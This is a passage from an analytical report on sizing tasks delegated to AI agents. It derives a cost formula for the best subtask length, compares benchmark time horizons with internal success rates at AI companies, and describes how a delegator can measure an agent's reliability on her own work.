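The formulas apply only if the failure rate rises steadily with context. If the rate stays flat up to some point and then climbs, handing off before that point gains nothing, and each agent should take as many steps as fit below it. In the arithmetic test, when both wrong sums and missing answer lines count as failures, the rate starts to climb at roughly 27,000 tokens, though that position is uncertain. With *h* at 0.02, single-step agents would then beat one agent from step 103 if each step adds 400 tokens, and from step 20 if each adds 2,000.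 An agent that prints long logs into its context therefore needs replacing sooner than one that writes them to a file.

Keeping one agent on a project doesn't eliminate handoffs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs from the amount of text a model can attend to at once. A model with a short context can still work through a long task if the software around it summarises earlier work and discards the original. Anchan and Sen treat this as a handoff like any other, even when the same agent continues. An agent left running all day may therefore lose information in handoffs timed by the software.

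### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then ran a version of the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and listed deposits, withdrawals, fees, and holds that a later entry released. Releases and reversals gave only the identifier of an entry 3 to 12 steps back, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. One system kept a single growing conversation. The other gave each agent five transactions and asked it to write a handoff note of about 300 tokens with the balance, the open holds, and the last twelve transactions.

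The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, the researchers had an agent do twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. They used these measurements to predict how often each system would succeed at three lengths, then compared the predictions with results from 100 ledgers at each length.

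| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five per agent, predicted | Five per agent, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude the percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong as well. The split system also did better at every length when judged by the final balance alone, scoring 64% against 49%, 18% against 4% and 10% against 0%. On 100 transactions, the single agent processed about 2 million input tokens per ledger because it reread its whole context at every step, while the split system processed 200,000.

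The predictions were never off by more than 9 percentage points. The relay's results test them better than the single agent's do, because the failure rates behind the predictions came from the single agent's runs. The researchers also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were finished, so the predictions weren't made in advance. Some of the single agent's failures came from a limit of 512 tokens per reply, which it reached on 5.1% of its calls, compared with 0.13% for the relay. The relay still did better on the ledgers where neither system reached the limit.

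Based on the measured values, the estimated crossover is at a depth of about 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. Every ledger had at least 20 transactions, so the experiment never showed a single agent winning on a short task and then losing on a longer one. Each relay agent handled five transactions, a number chosen before the measurements. The square-root formula later gave 4.8, but nobody tested agents with two, ten or twenty transactions to see whether they did worse. The evidence also comes from one small model at a low reasoning setting, on one task. A stronger model might stay accurate over much longer contexts, which would move the crossover to a greater depth.

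The task also made handoffs easy. No entry referred back more than twelve transactions, and the note listed the last twelve, so a well-written note had everything the next agent needed. The researcher with the optimiser can't write such a rule, because she doesn't know which of today's failed attempts will matter when she interprets the ablations. She could repeat the experiment by having one agent continue from its full history and another start from a note, then comparing the results, but a useful estimate takes many repetitions. Even with 100 ledgers, the estimated handoff loss was 0.036 with an uncertainty range of −0.10 to 0.18, which includes both no loss and a loss five times the estimate.

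## The case for sizing tasks by expected cost

Developers who write about delegating to agents mostly agree that a subtask should be well within what the agent can do reliably. Raykar, in *The quality of AI-assisted software depends on unit of work management* (2025), recommends small units of work, each ending at a checkpoint that a person can read. He reads METR's results as showing that GPT-5 completes two-hour tasks about 70% of the time, but he puts the figure near 40% for his own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. His preferred unit is the user story, a short description of one thing that a user of the software will be able to do.

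Pair Team's *Task Sizing for AI Agents* recommends tasks that fill a focused session of one to three hours, such as adding a search function to a list of patients. Changing the curve of a button's corners is too small, because explaining the change takes longer than making it. A whole login system is too large, because the agent has to make too many design decisions. Vaughan's *Task Decomposition for Codex CLI* (2026) instead sizes tasks by how a person would review them. If a person would review the change as a single pull request (a set of code changes submitted together), it is a single agent task. He warns against breaking a three-file change into nine sessions, because coordinating and reviewing them can take longer than the work itself would have taken.

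These rules come from experience, and nobody seems to have tested them against other sizes. Pair Team's hours also measure the length of a session with an agent, which may get through far more than three hours of human work in that time. None of the rules comes with a reason for choosing three hours over one or eight. The third view of subtask size is that the number should come from adding up the costs.

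### A formula for the best length

The calculation below is original to this report. It finds the subtask length that takes the least human time per hour of finished work, including time spent on failed attempts.

Suppose an agent's failure rate per hour is constant throughout a task. If its 50% horizon is *H* hours, each additional *H* hours halves its chance of success, so it completes a subtask of length *L* with probability 2^(−*L*/*H*). Toby Ord proposed this curve for METR's data in 2025. It is simpler than METR's logistic curve and agrees with it at the 50% horizon.

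Suppose also that every attempt takes the delegator a fixed *c* hours to give instructions, start the check and merge, plus *a* hours of checking per hour of subtask length. The check catches every failure and never rejects good work. When an attempt fails, the agent tries again with the same chance of success.

An agent that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Each attempt takes *c* + *aL* hours of human time, and a success delivers *L* hours of finished work. The human time per finished hour is therefore

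$$f(L) = \frac{c + aL}{L \cdot 2^{-L/H}} = \left(\frac{c}{L} + a\right)e^{L/M}, \qquad M = \frac{H}{\ln 2}$$

*M*, about 1.44 times the 50% horizon, is the average task length the agent gets through before a fatal error. As *L* grows, the fixed cost spreads over more hours and *c*/*L* shrinks, but the exponential grows because more attempts fail. The cost is lowest where the derivative of *f* is zero, which happens when

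$$aL^2 + cL - cM = 0$$

The positive solution is the best length:

$$L^* = \frac{c}{2a}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{4aM}{c}} - 1\right)$$

At one extreme, checking takes the same time for a long subtask as for a short one, so *a* is zero and every attempt costs the same. The best length is then *M*, or 1.44*H*, which yields the most finished work per attempt on average. The agent succeeds on only 37% of subtasks that long. Shorter subtasks would succeed more often but yield less finished work per attempt.

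If checking time grows with task length, and checking *M* hours of work takes much longer than the fixed cost, the best length *L*\* is close to √(*cM*/*a*). It then halves if the fixed cost falls to a quarter of its value or if the checking time per hour of work quadruples.

### A four-hour horizon

The table assumes an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and the 15-minute fixed cost from the researcher's project, so *c* is 0.25. It compares two checking costs. At *a* = 0.05, the researcher spends three minutes checking each hour of work, which might be enough if a good test suite does most of the checking. At *a* = 0.3, she spends 18 minutes, which is closer to reading the code carefully.

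| Subtask length | Chance of success | Human hours per finished hour, *a* = 0.05 | Human hours per finished hour, *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 1 hour | 84% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 1.8 hours | 73% | 0.26 | **0.60** |
| 2.5 hours | 65% | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 3.4 hours | 55% | **0.22** | 0.68 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0.33 | 1.33 |

When checks are quick, the best subtask length is about 3.4 hours, and the researcher spends 13 minutes per hour of finished work. One-hour subtasks take 60% more of her time than this, and eight-hour subtasks take slightly less than one-hour ones. When checks are slow, the best length is about 1.8 hours. One-hour subtasks take only 9% more of her time than the best length, but eight-hour subtasks would take more of her time than doing everything herself.

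If her 40-hour project could be cut anywhere, quick checks would mean about 12 subtasks and 9 hours of her time, while slow checks would mean about 22 subtasks and 24 hours. The time each check takes therefore matters more to her than the exact size of the subtasks.

The cost curve is also flat around its lowest point. A 2.5-hour subtask costs within 4% of the minimum in both columns, so a delegator who doesn't know whether her checking cost is 0.05 or 0.3 loses little by choosing a size in between. She can also move a boundary by half an hour to where the work is easy to check. For the ablations, that might mean grouping two or three experiments that share a baseline.

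### The best success rate depends on the costs

The success rate at the best task length depends only on the ratio *aH*/*c*, so neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon that METR publishes is the right size to aim for in general. With a four-hour horizon and 15 minutes of fixed overhead, a 50% success rate is the right target only if checking takes less than two minutes per hour of work. An 80% rate is right only if checking takes about 41 minutes per hour, and at that point the researcher would do better to work by hand.

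The next table keeps the four-hour horizon and the 18 minutes of checking per hour, and changes only the fixed cost.

| Fixed cost per attempt | Best length | Chance of success | Human hours per finished hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.0 hours | 59% | 1.07 |
| 15 minutes | 1.8 hours | 73% | 0.60 |
| 5 minutes | 1.1 hours | 82% | 0.45 |
| 1 minute | 32 minutes | 91% | 0.36 |
| 1 second | 4 minutes | 99% | 0.31 |

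The bottom rows describe projects where software writes the instructions and merges the results, as in the Hanoi run. Projects where a person writes a page of instructions for each subtask are nearer the top. Even at one second, the cost stays above 0.3 because somebody still checks every hour of work.

The main objection to splitting up work is handoff loss, but it affects the best subtask length less than one might expect. If starting from a summary multiplies an agent's chance of success by 0.9 at every subtask length, the expected cost rises by 11% at every length and the best length doesn't change. In Anchan and Sen's formula, the best length increases with handoff loss, but their model has no checks between agents, so the losses accumulate. Here, a check between agents catches the failures, and the delegator pays for another attempt.

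Handoff loss weakens the case for splitting a task, since undivided work has no handoffs. With three minutes of checking per hour of work, two four-hour subtasks take less human time than one eight-hour run unless the handoff cuts the second agent's chance of success nearly in half. But a check can't catch every kind of handoff loss, because a write-up that leaves out the crashed ablation runs may still read well.

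The decision whether to delegate can change abruptly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result, and who redoes the task when she finds an error. Small changes in her ability or the AI's can move the best choice from doing the work herself to delegating with checks, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them. The formula above has a similar threshold. With a four-hour horizon and 15 minutes of fixed overhead per piece, a researcher who needs 35 minutes to check an hour of work should delegate it in pieces of about 1.4 hours, while one who needs 37 minutes shouldn't delegate it at any size. The choice matters little near the threshold, because delegating saves or wastes only a few percent of her time.

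### How often a long computation should save its work

Computer engineers solved a closely related problem fifty years ago. A program that runs for days may crash, so it periodically saves its state and restarts from the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a crash. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that people were choosing the interval by rules of thumb with little justification. With *T_s* for the time a save takes and *T_f* for the average time between failures, he found that the best interval is approximately

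$$T_c = \sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f}$$

He applied it to an IBM 360/50 computer on which a save took 15 seconds and a job failed about once every 15 hours. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

The square root comes from balancing two kinds of lost time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that total waste is lowest when the time spent saving equals the expected time lost to errors. The 2 is there because Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average, so the program loses half an interval of work.

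A delegator who checks only at the end of a subtask is worse off, because she finds a failure only after the agent has finished. *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) studies the computer equivalent, silent errors, which corrupt a result without stopping the program. In the paper's model, the program verifies its work before each save. If a verification takes *V* hours, a save takes *C* hours, and the only errors are silent ones that arrive every *M* hours on average, the best interval between saves is approximately √((*V* + *C*)*M*). The factor of 2 in the formula for immediately detected failures is absent because a silent error wastes a whole interval of work.

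Their formula for the expected time per interval matches the one above when saving and recovering take no time and *a* is 1. Repeating an hour of computation takes an hour, but an hour of failed agent work takes only *a* hours of the delegator's time. The smaller *a* is, the less time she loses to a failure, and the longer her subtasks should be.

Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, tested the square-root formula in simulations. It worked well when failures came once a day, began to lose accuracy when they came every six hours, and failed completely when they came every 15 minutes and a save took five minutes. When saving takes at least twice the average time between failures, his improved formula sets the interval equal to that average time, which is the counterpart of the 37% case above.

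An agent with a four-hour horizon fails often enough that the shortcut √(*cM*/*a*) overestimates the best subtask size. It gives 2.2 hours where the full formula gives 1.8, and 5.4 hours where the full formula gives 3.4. Using the shortcut's sizes adds only about 1% to human time in the first case and 10% in the second, but the full formula takes no longer to use.

Benoit and colleagues also considered adding quick verifications between saves. In their example, a save takes 20 units of time and a verification takes 1. Verifying three times per save is best, and it lowers the overhead from 56% to 51% of the error-free running time. When all errors are silent, the best number of verifications per save is roughly √(*C*/*V*), where *C* is the time a save takes and *V* is the time a verification takes. By analogy, if writing instructions and merging take the researcher 15 minutes and reading a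 test result takes her one minute, she should check about four test results during each subtask and stop the agent when one fails. She would get some of the early warning that very small steps provide without writing four sets of instructions.

### Published estimates of the same costs

The checking cost per hour is the hardest input to estimate. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, provides one measurement. Experts completed realistic tasks, and other experts graded the results against work done by models. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of claims about the time AI saves, a task took an expert 404 minutes on average and reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. With *a* = 0.27 and the same horizon and fixed cost as before, the formula above gives a best length of 1.9 hours.

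The time graders spend reviewing work is only a rough guide to how long a delegator would spend. Graders may need longer to understand the task because they didn't write the instructions, but a delegator who has to put her name to the work may read it more closely.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time delegation saves when an expert reviews everything. In their simplest workflow, the expert tries the model once and redoes the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is the model's time, plus the review time, plus the time the expert needs to do the task multiplied by the chance of failure. By this estimate, GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 times as fast with one attempt and 1.39 times as fast with repeated attempts. *Counting the Bandages* objects that this treats every rejected draft as worthless. If the expert could fix bad drafts in no time, the one-attempt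 figure would be 3.56, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56.

The same workflow can replace the retries in the length formula. If the researcher redoes failed subtasks herself, her time per finished hour is

$$\frac{c}{L} + a + 1 - 2^{-L/H}$$

Without retries, the best subtask length no longer depends on *a*, because she checks every subtask exactly once. With a four-hour horizon and 15 minutes of fixed overhead, it is about 1 hour 20 minutes, and the agent succeeds 79% of the time. When checks are quick, she spends 0.44 hours per hour of finished work, twice as much as with retries. When checks are slow, she spends 0.69 hours, compared with 0.60 with retries, so retrying saves more time when checks are quick.

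In *Agent Economics*, Margot Stakenborg (2026) worked out a similar trade-off in dollars. She assumed a 50% horizon of 5 hours, $17.60 of computing per hour of task length, and a person who costs $150 an hour. She also assumed that oversight takes 15% of the human time and each handoff costs $15. Under these assumptions, one agent attempting a 24-hour task needs about 28 tries on average and costs 4.3 times as much as a person. The best split was usually four to eight pieces of three to six hours each.

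She estimates that the split task would cost one to two times as much as a person, but the figures in her table suggest it would cost much less. Six four-hour pieces at $195 each, plus handoffs, come to about $1,250, against $3,600 for the person. She also appears to count the cost of oversight only once per finished piece, however many attempts it took, which favours longer pieces. If somebody reviews every attempt, the formula above gives a piece length of 1.5 hours and a success rate of 82% with her inputs.

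Her update, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, does include the cost of every review. If each review takes 20% of the task's length, human checking makes up about 63% of the total cost, or 45% to 70% across a range of plausible inputs. Cheaper models would change the best task size only modestly, because most of the cost that grows with task length is a person's time. Delegating an undivided 40-hour task to an agent with a five-hour horizon would cost about $37,000, compared with $6,000 for a person to do it.

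### What the calculation assumes

The formula's assumptions are all simplifications, and the assumption that retries are independent is doubtful, given how often GPT-5 failed the same METR task on every run. Young noticed the same pattern in 1974, writing that failures cluster "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." A researcher whose agent keeps failing has to rewrite the instructions or do the work herself, so the redo-by-hand version of the formula fits her situation better. The retry and redo-by-hand versions put the best task length between 1.3 and 1.8 hours when checks are expensive, and between 1.3 and 3.4 hours when they are cheap.

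The formula assumes a perfect check, so a failure adds only one more attempt, but a failure that nobody notices can ruin everything built on top of it. Even for numerical computing, where a program can compare results with known physical laws, *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) calls perfect detectors "more a perspective than an actual proposal." It cites one simple detector that finds about half the errors.

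The assumption of a constant failure rate matters less for short subtasks. With METR's logistic curve and β = 1, the best length is exactly √(*cH*/*a*), which gives 1.8 hours with expensive checks and 4.5 hours with cheap ones. The constant-rate formula gave 1.8 and 3.4 hours. If the risk of failure falls during a run, as Ord now thinks it probably does, longer subtasks cost less than the constant-rate formula predicts.

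Horizons keep growing, and a measured horizon may also be wrong for the work in question. Suppose benchmarks put the agent's 50% horizon at 4 hours, but on the researcher's codebase it is 2. If checks take a lot of her time, she should hand over 1.2-hour pieces. If she sticks to 1.8-hour pieces, she spends 0.82 hours per hour of finished work, only 7% more than she needed to. But she had planned on 0.60, so the 40-hour project takes 33 hours of her time instead of 24.

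## Whether benchmark horizons describe the work people delegate

The formula for the best subtask length uses a 50% horizon, and METR's are the easiest to find. METR measures them on tasks that come with full instructions and that a program can score, but most jobs don't come that way. When METR published its first horizons in March 2025, it said it was unclear how the rapid growth in these abilities translated into real-world impact. At the time, agents couldn't reliably do even fairly simple office work such as remote executive assistance. Two AI companies have since published success rates for tasks their own staff gave to agents, and those rates imply much shorter horizons than the benchmark does.

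### Success rates inside OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported how often coding agents finished its researchers' tasks without help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI explained how it produces such figures in an earlier report, in September. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken, without timing anyone doing the same work. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may raise the success rate because vague tasks are less likely to have clear outcomes.

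The September report also counted a task as successful even if a researcher stepped in to steer the agent. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. This is how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, even though its agents still failed about two in three tasks of four to eight hours in October when working alone.

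Fitting METR's curve to the two October rates gives a rough 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. This places the bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their ends. The March rates give 51 minutes. Both horizons are far below METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With only two points, the curve fits exactly and can't be tested, so only the size of the gap means much here.

Suppose the researcher with the 40-hour optimiser project accepts the 12-hour horizon and spends 18 minutes carefully reading the agent's code for each hour of work. Using the formula, she hands over 3.4-hour pieces and expects 82% of them to succeed and the project to take 18 hours of her time. If 46% succeed, as at OpenAI, it takes 32 hours. Shorter pieces would help only a little. With a horizon of 2.2 hours, the best length is about 1.3 hours, and the project still takes 30 hours of her time.

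OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its figures may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. These changes could bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of it, which raises the success rate even if the model hasn't improved. But the September report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower the rate.

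The success rate depends far more on the kind of work than on its length. OpenAI's report gives rates for three specific tasks. Two news reports, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, add others.

| Kind of work | Level of detail | Success without help |
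|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | specific task | 72% |
| Communication | broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | specific task | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | specific task | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | specific task | 25% |

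Whether any of these rates is good enough depends on the costs. In the cost formula, a success rate of *p* makes the human time per finished hour (*c*/*L* + *a*)/*p*. Delegating therefore saves time only if

$$p > \frac{c}{L} + a$$

For three-hour subtasks with 15 minutes of fixed overhead, the threshold is 38% when the researcher reads the code carefully, and 13% when a good test suite cuts her checking to three minutes per hour. At OpenAI's rates, she should delegate the write-up and the analysis of the ablations in either case. Connecting the optimiser to the codebase, which resembles research infrastructure, would only just be worth delegating if she has to read everything, and launching the runs wouldn't be.

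That comparison treats all the rates as if they applied to three-hour tasks. Monitoring a training run may involve much less work than writing inference code, which would explain part of the difference between 79% and 25%.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same kind of data to criticize benchmark horizons more broadly. He puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure is based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He compares these with benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

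Naam estimated those long values from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, using the rule of thumb that each five-point increase doubles METR's 80% horizon. The METR chart he uses stops at 4 hours, so part of the gap comes from extrapolation.

The main reply to Naam is that METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert in the particular field might be much faster, by as much as ten times on some estimates. Naam reports this point himself and answers that his gaps are far larger than tenfold. But a tenfold correction would reduce them to about 3 times for OpenAI and 4 times for Google, which is less than a year of growth at METR's recent rates.

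The same correction matters to anyone who plans with a METR horizon. The researcher knows her codebase and estimates the length of each piece in her own hours. If she works ten times as fast as METR's typical newcomer would, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to only 1.2 hours of her time. Her speed advantage is probably smaller than that on most tasks, but she can't find its size in METR's data.

Another reply is that researchers give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and that the agents' tools sometimes break. Such failures reduce the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. For example, an agent given only clear requests might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If 15% of requests fail regardless of length, the 50% horizon falls to 2.8 hours and the 80% horizon to 15 minutes. The 80% horizon falls further because it allows only 20% of requests to fail, and these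 failures use up most of that.

Naam already raises OpenAI's figure to allow for this, so ambiguity can't explain the whole gap. A delegator should count all failures caused by ambiguity in her own estimate, since she has to deal with them like any others. She can reduce them by writing better instructions, but the time this takes adds to the fixed overhead of each subtask.

He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The rough curves above suggest the same. Between March and October, their 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, but their 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes may be luck, since the curves extend far below the shortest tasks in the data and don't adjust for ambiguity.

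### What the benchmark tasks leave out

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from differences between benchmark tasks and real work that METR listed when it first published its horizons. A program scores every task, so few tasks call for value judgements. No task involves other agents, and few penalise a single mistake heavily or require the agent to manage a limited resource. The environment changes only when the agent changes it.

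METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored its tasks on them. No model in that paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The best of those models had a horizon of about an hour, so the 30% figure is long out of date. The messier half may also have contained more of the long tasks, so length may explain some of the failures.

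Some of Witkin's other objections affect how well horizons apply to private code. METR says that about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of its first suite had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Tasks in a company's internal codebase have no public solutions. Witkin also doubts METR's human completion times, because METR averaged about three successful attempts per task, recruited mostly through its staff's contacts, and paid people by the hour. People who worked slowly earned more, although METR added bonuses for speed and success.

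Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, saw the opposite incentive in the same payment scheme, since people could gain by guessing quickly or giving up and moving to tasks where they expected to earn more. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the payments are weak evidence that the published horizons are too long.

Horizons depend heavily on the domain, which Epoch AI gives as one reason agents with a one-hour horizon had automated so little, even though most emails take less than an hour to write. If METR had used chess, the same method would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, the best system at the time scored a little over 40%, while people scored about 73%. OSWorld scores have presumably risen since, but the comparison still shows that one horizon can't describe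 every kind of work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. A published software horizon is therefore more likely to hold for code with good tests than for a grant application or a lab budget.

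Epoch AI also points to reliability, since real work often needs a success rate of 95% or more and horizons at that level are far shorter. People don't always succeed either. Only about half of the attempts by METR's paid professionals on one-hour tasks succeeded, but many failed because the person lacked the expertise or got bored, so we can't infer much from those failures about how reliably people do their own jobs.

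Epoch AI's remaining reason is that real tasks depend on context the model may not have. A model can write a good reply to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or when she is free. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that tasks at work are often tied to other tasks, that goals shift during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

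Supplying that context is part of the fixed time each delegation takes. With the researcher's 15 minutes of fixed time and careful checking, even an agent that never fails saves time only on tasks longer than about 21 minutes, and most emails take less time than that.

Epoch AI also uses the point to argue against splitting work as finely as possible. Very small pieces depend on context from one another, and when something fails, it is hard to tell which piece caused it. Automating every one-second task would therefore not be enough to automate the whole economy.

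### Work without a quick score

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, was partly an attempt to measure such work. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Newsroom America links this to training, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Two tasks are a small sample, but they come from the organisation that produces the most widely quoted horizons.

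METR has also tried measuring agents by cost on a real project, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

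Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of human work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest has an exact score that every competitor can compute, so research without one is probably harder for agents.

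Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tables has learned to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each question, $3,000 of model usage, computing time and, after an extension, six days. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

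The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without help, debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. Both authors said the starting hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

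The agents lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue and for how long. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of schedule. Each started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the result was negative. Each finished with more than half of its model usage budget unspent.

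More feedback didn't help. The agents had AI reviewers, whose criticisms largely matched those the human authors made later. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of reconsidering the choice that had caused the trouble. They also ran over the page limit, which alone would have been grounds for rejection.

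This evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Another model running in its own software, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the papers. Developers have released stronger models since, but OpenAI researchers who work with such models see similar weaknesses. According to Infobae, they told the company that agents lack research taste and that the agents' output needs close review before anyone builds larger experiments on it.

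The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do days of engineering, so a long engineering horizon is weak evidence of how long they can work without a person checking their choices. The researcher could let an agent set up and run all sixteen hours of ablations if she decides which components to test. If she lets the agent decide that too, she should look at its plan and first results before the large runs start, even if the agent has worked only a few hours.

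### Measuring a local horizon

The most useful number for a planner is the agent's success rate on her own tasks, at roughly the size she means to delegate. She can measure it by delegating the next twenty such tasks, whether or not they look promising. Before the agent starts each one, she writes down how long it would take her. She counts a success only if she would accept the result without repairs, and failures caused by vague requests or broken tools still count. She also records the minutes she spends on instructions and checking, because the formula uses those too.

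Twenty runs should each use a different task. If an agent repeats its successes and failures as often as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks near its horizon, five runs on each of four tasks give only about as much information as one run on each of five or six tasks.

The uncertainty after *n* trials with an observed success rate p̂ comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

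With *z* = 1.96, it gives a 95% interval. The table applies it to an agent that succeeds on 80% of trials.

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

If the twenty tasks took two hours each and the failure rate per hour is constant, a success rate between 58% and 92% implies a 50% horizon between 2.6 and 16 hours. With careful checking, the best subtask length would then be between 1.4 and 4.1 hours, or 2.3 hours at the observed 80% success rate. If she uses 2.3-hour subtasks, she spends about 10% more time than necessary when the true horizon is at the bottom of the range and 5% more when it is at the top.

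Twenty trials are therefore enough to choose a task size, but not to promise a delivery date, because over the same range the 40-hour project takes anywhere from 18 to 31 hours of her time. Twenty trials are also enough to separate the kinds of work an agent does well from those it does badly. An agent that succeeds on 5 of 20 tasks has a confidence interval of 11% to 47%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for 16 of 20.

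Twenty trials on two-hour tasks, with careful checking, take the researcher 17 hours, but the successful ones produce work she needed anyway. The larger problem is that her whole project contains only about twenty tasks of that size, spread over several kinds of work, so she won't have a usable estimate until it is nearly over. A team that pools its records can have one within weeks, if its members work on similar code and judge success the same way.

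## Whether the risk of failure builds up evenly

The researcher learns how often an agent finishes a two-hour task by running twenty trials. To predict its success on one-hour or four-hour tasks, she also needs to know how the risk of failure builds up as tasks get longer. The cost formula is based on the risk building up evenly, with the same failure rate in every hour. If the rate falls during a run, an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than a new agent, and splitting the work gives up that advantage. A new agent is the better choice if the rate rises.

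### A half-life for agents

The constant failure rate comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which re-analysed METR's first results, on 170 tasks. The paper proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of task length, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, which gives the curve used in the cost formula. On that curve, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes 70% of two-hour tasks should finish 49% of four-hour tasks and 24% of eight-hour ones. Ord uses the rule to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two, since a 50% chance of finishing the first day's work means only a 25% chance of finishing both.

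The model treats a task as a long chain of steps, where a failure at any step ends the attempt. Only the total length affects the risk, so one 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed.

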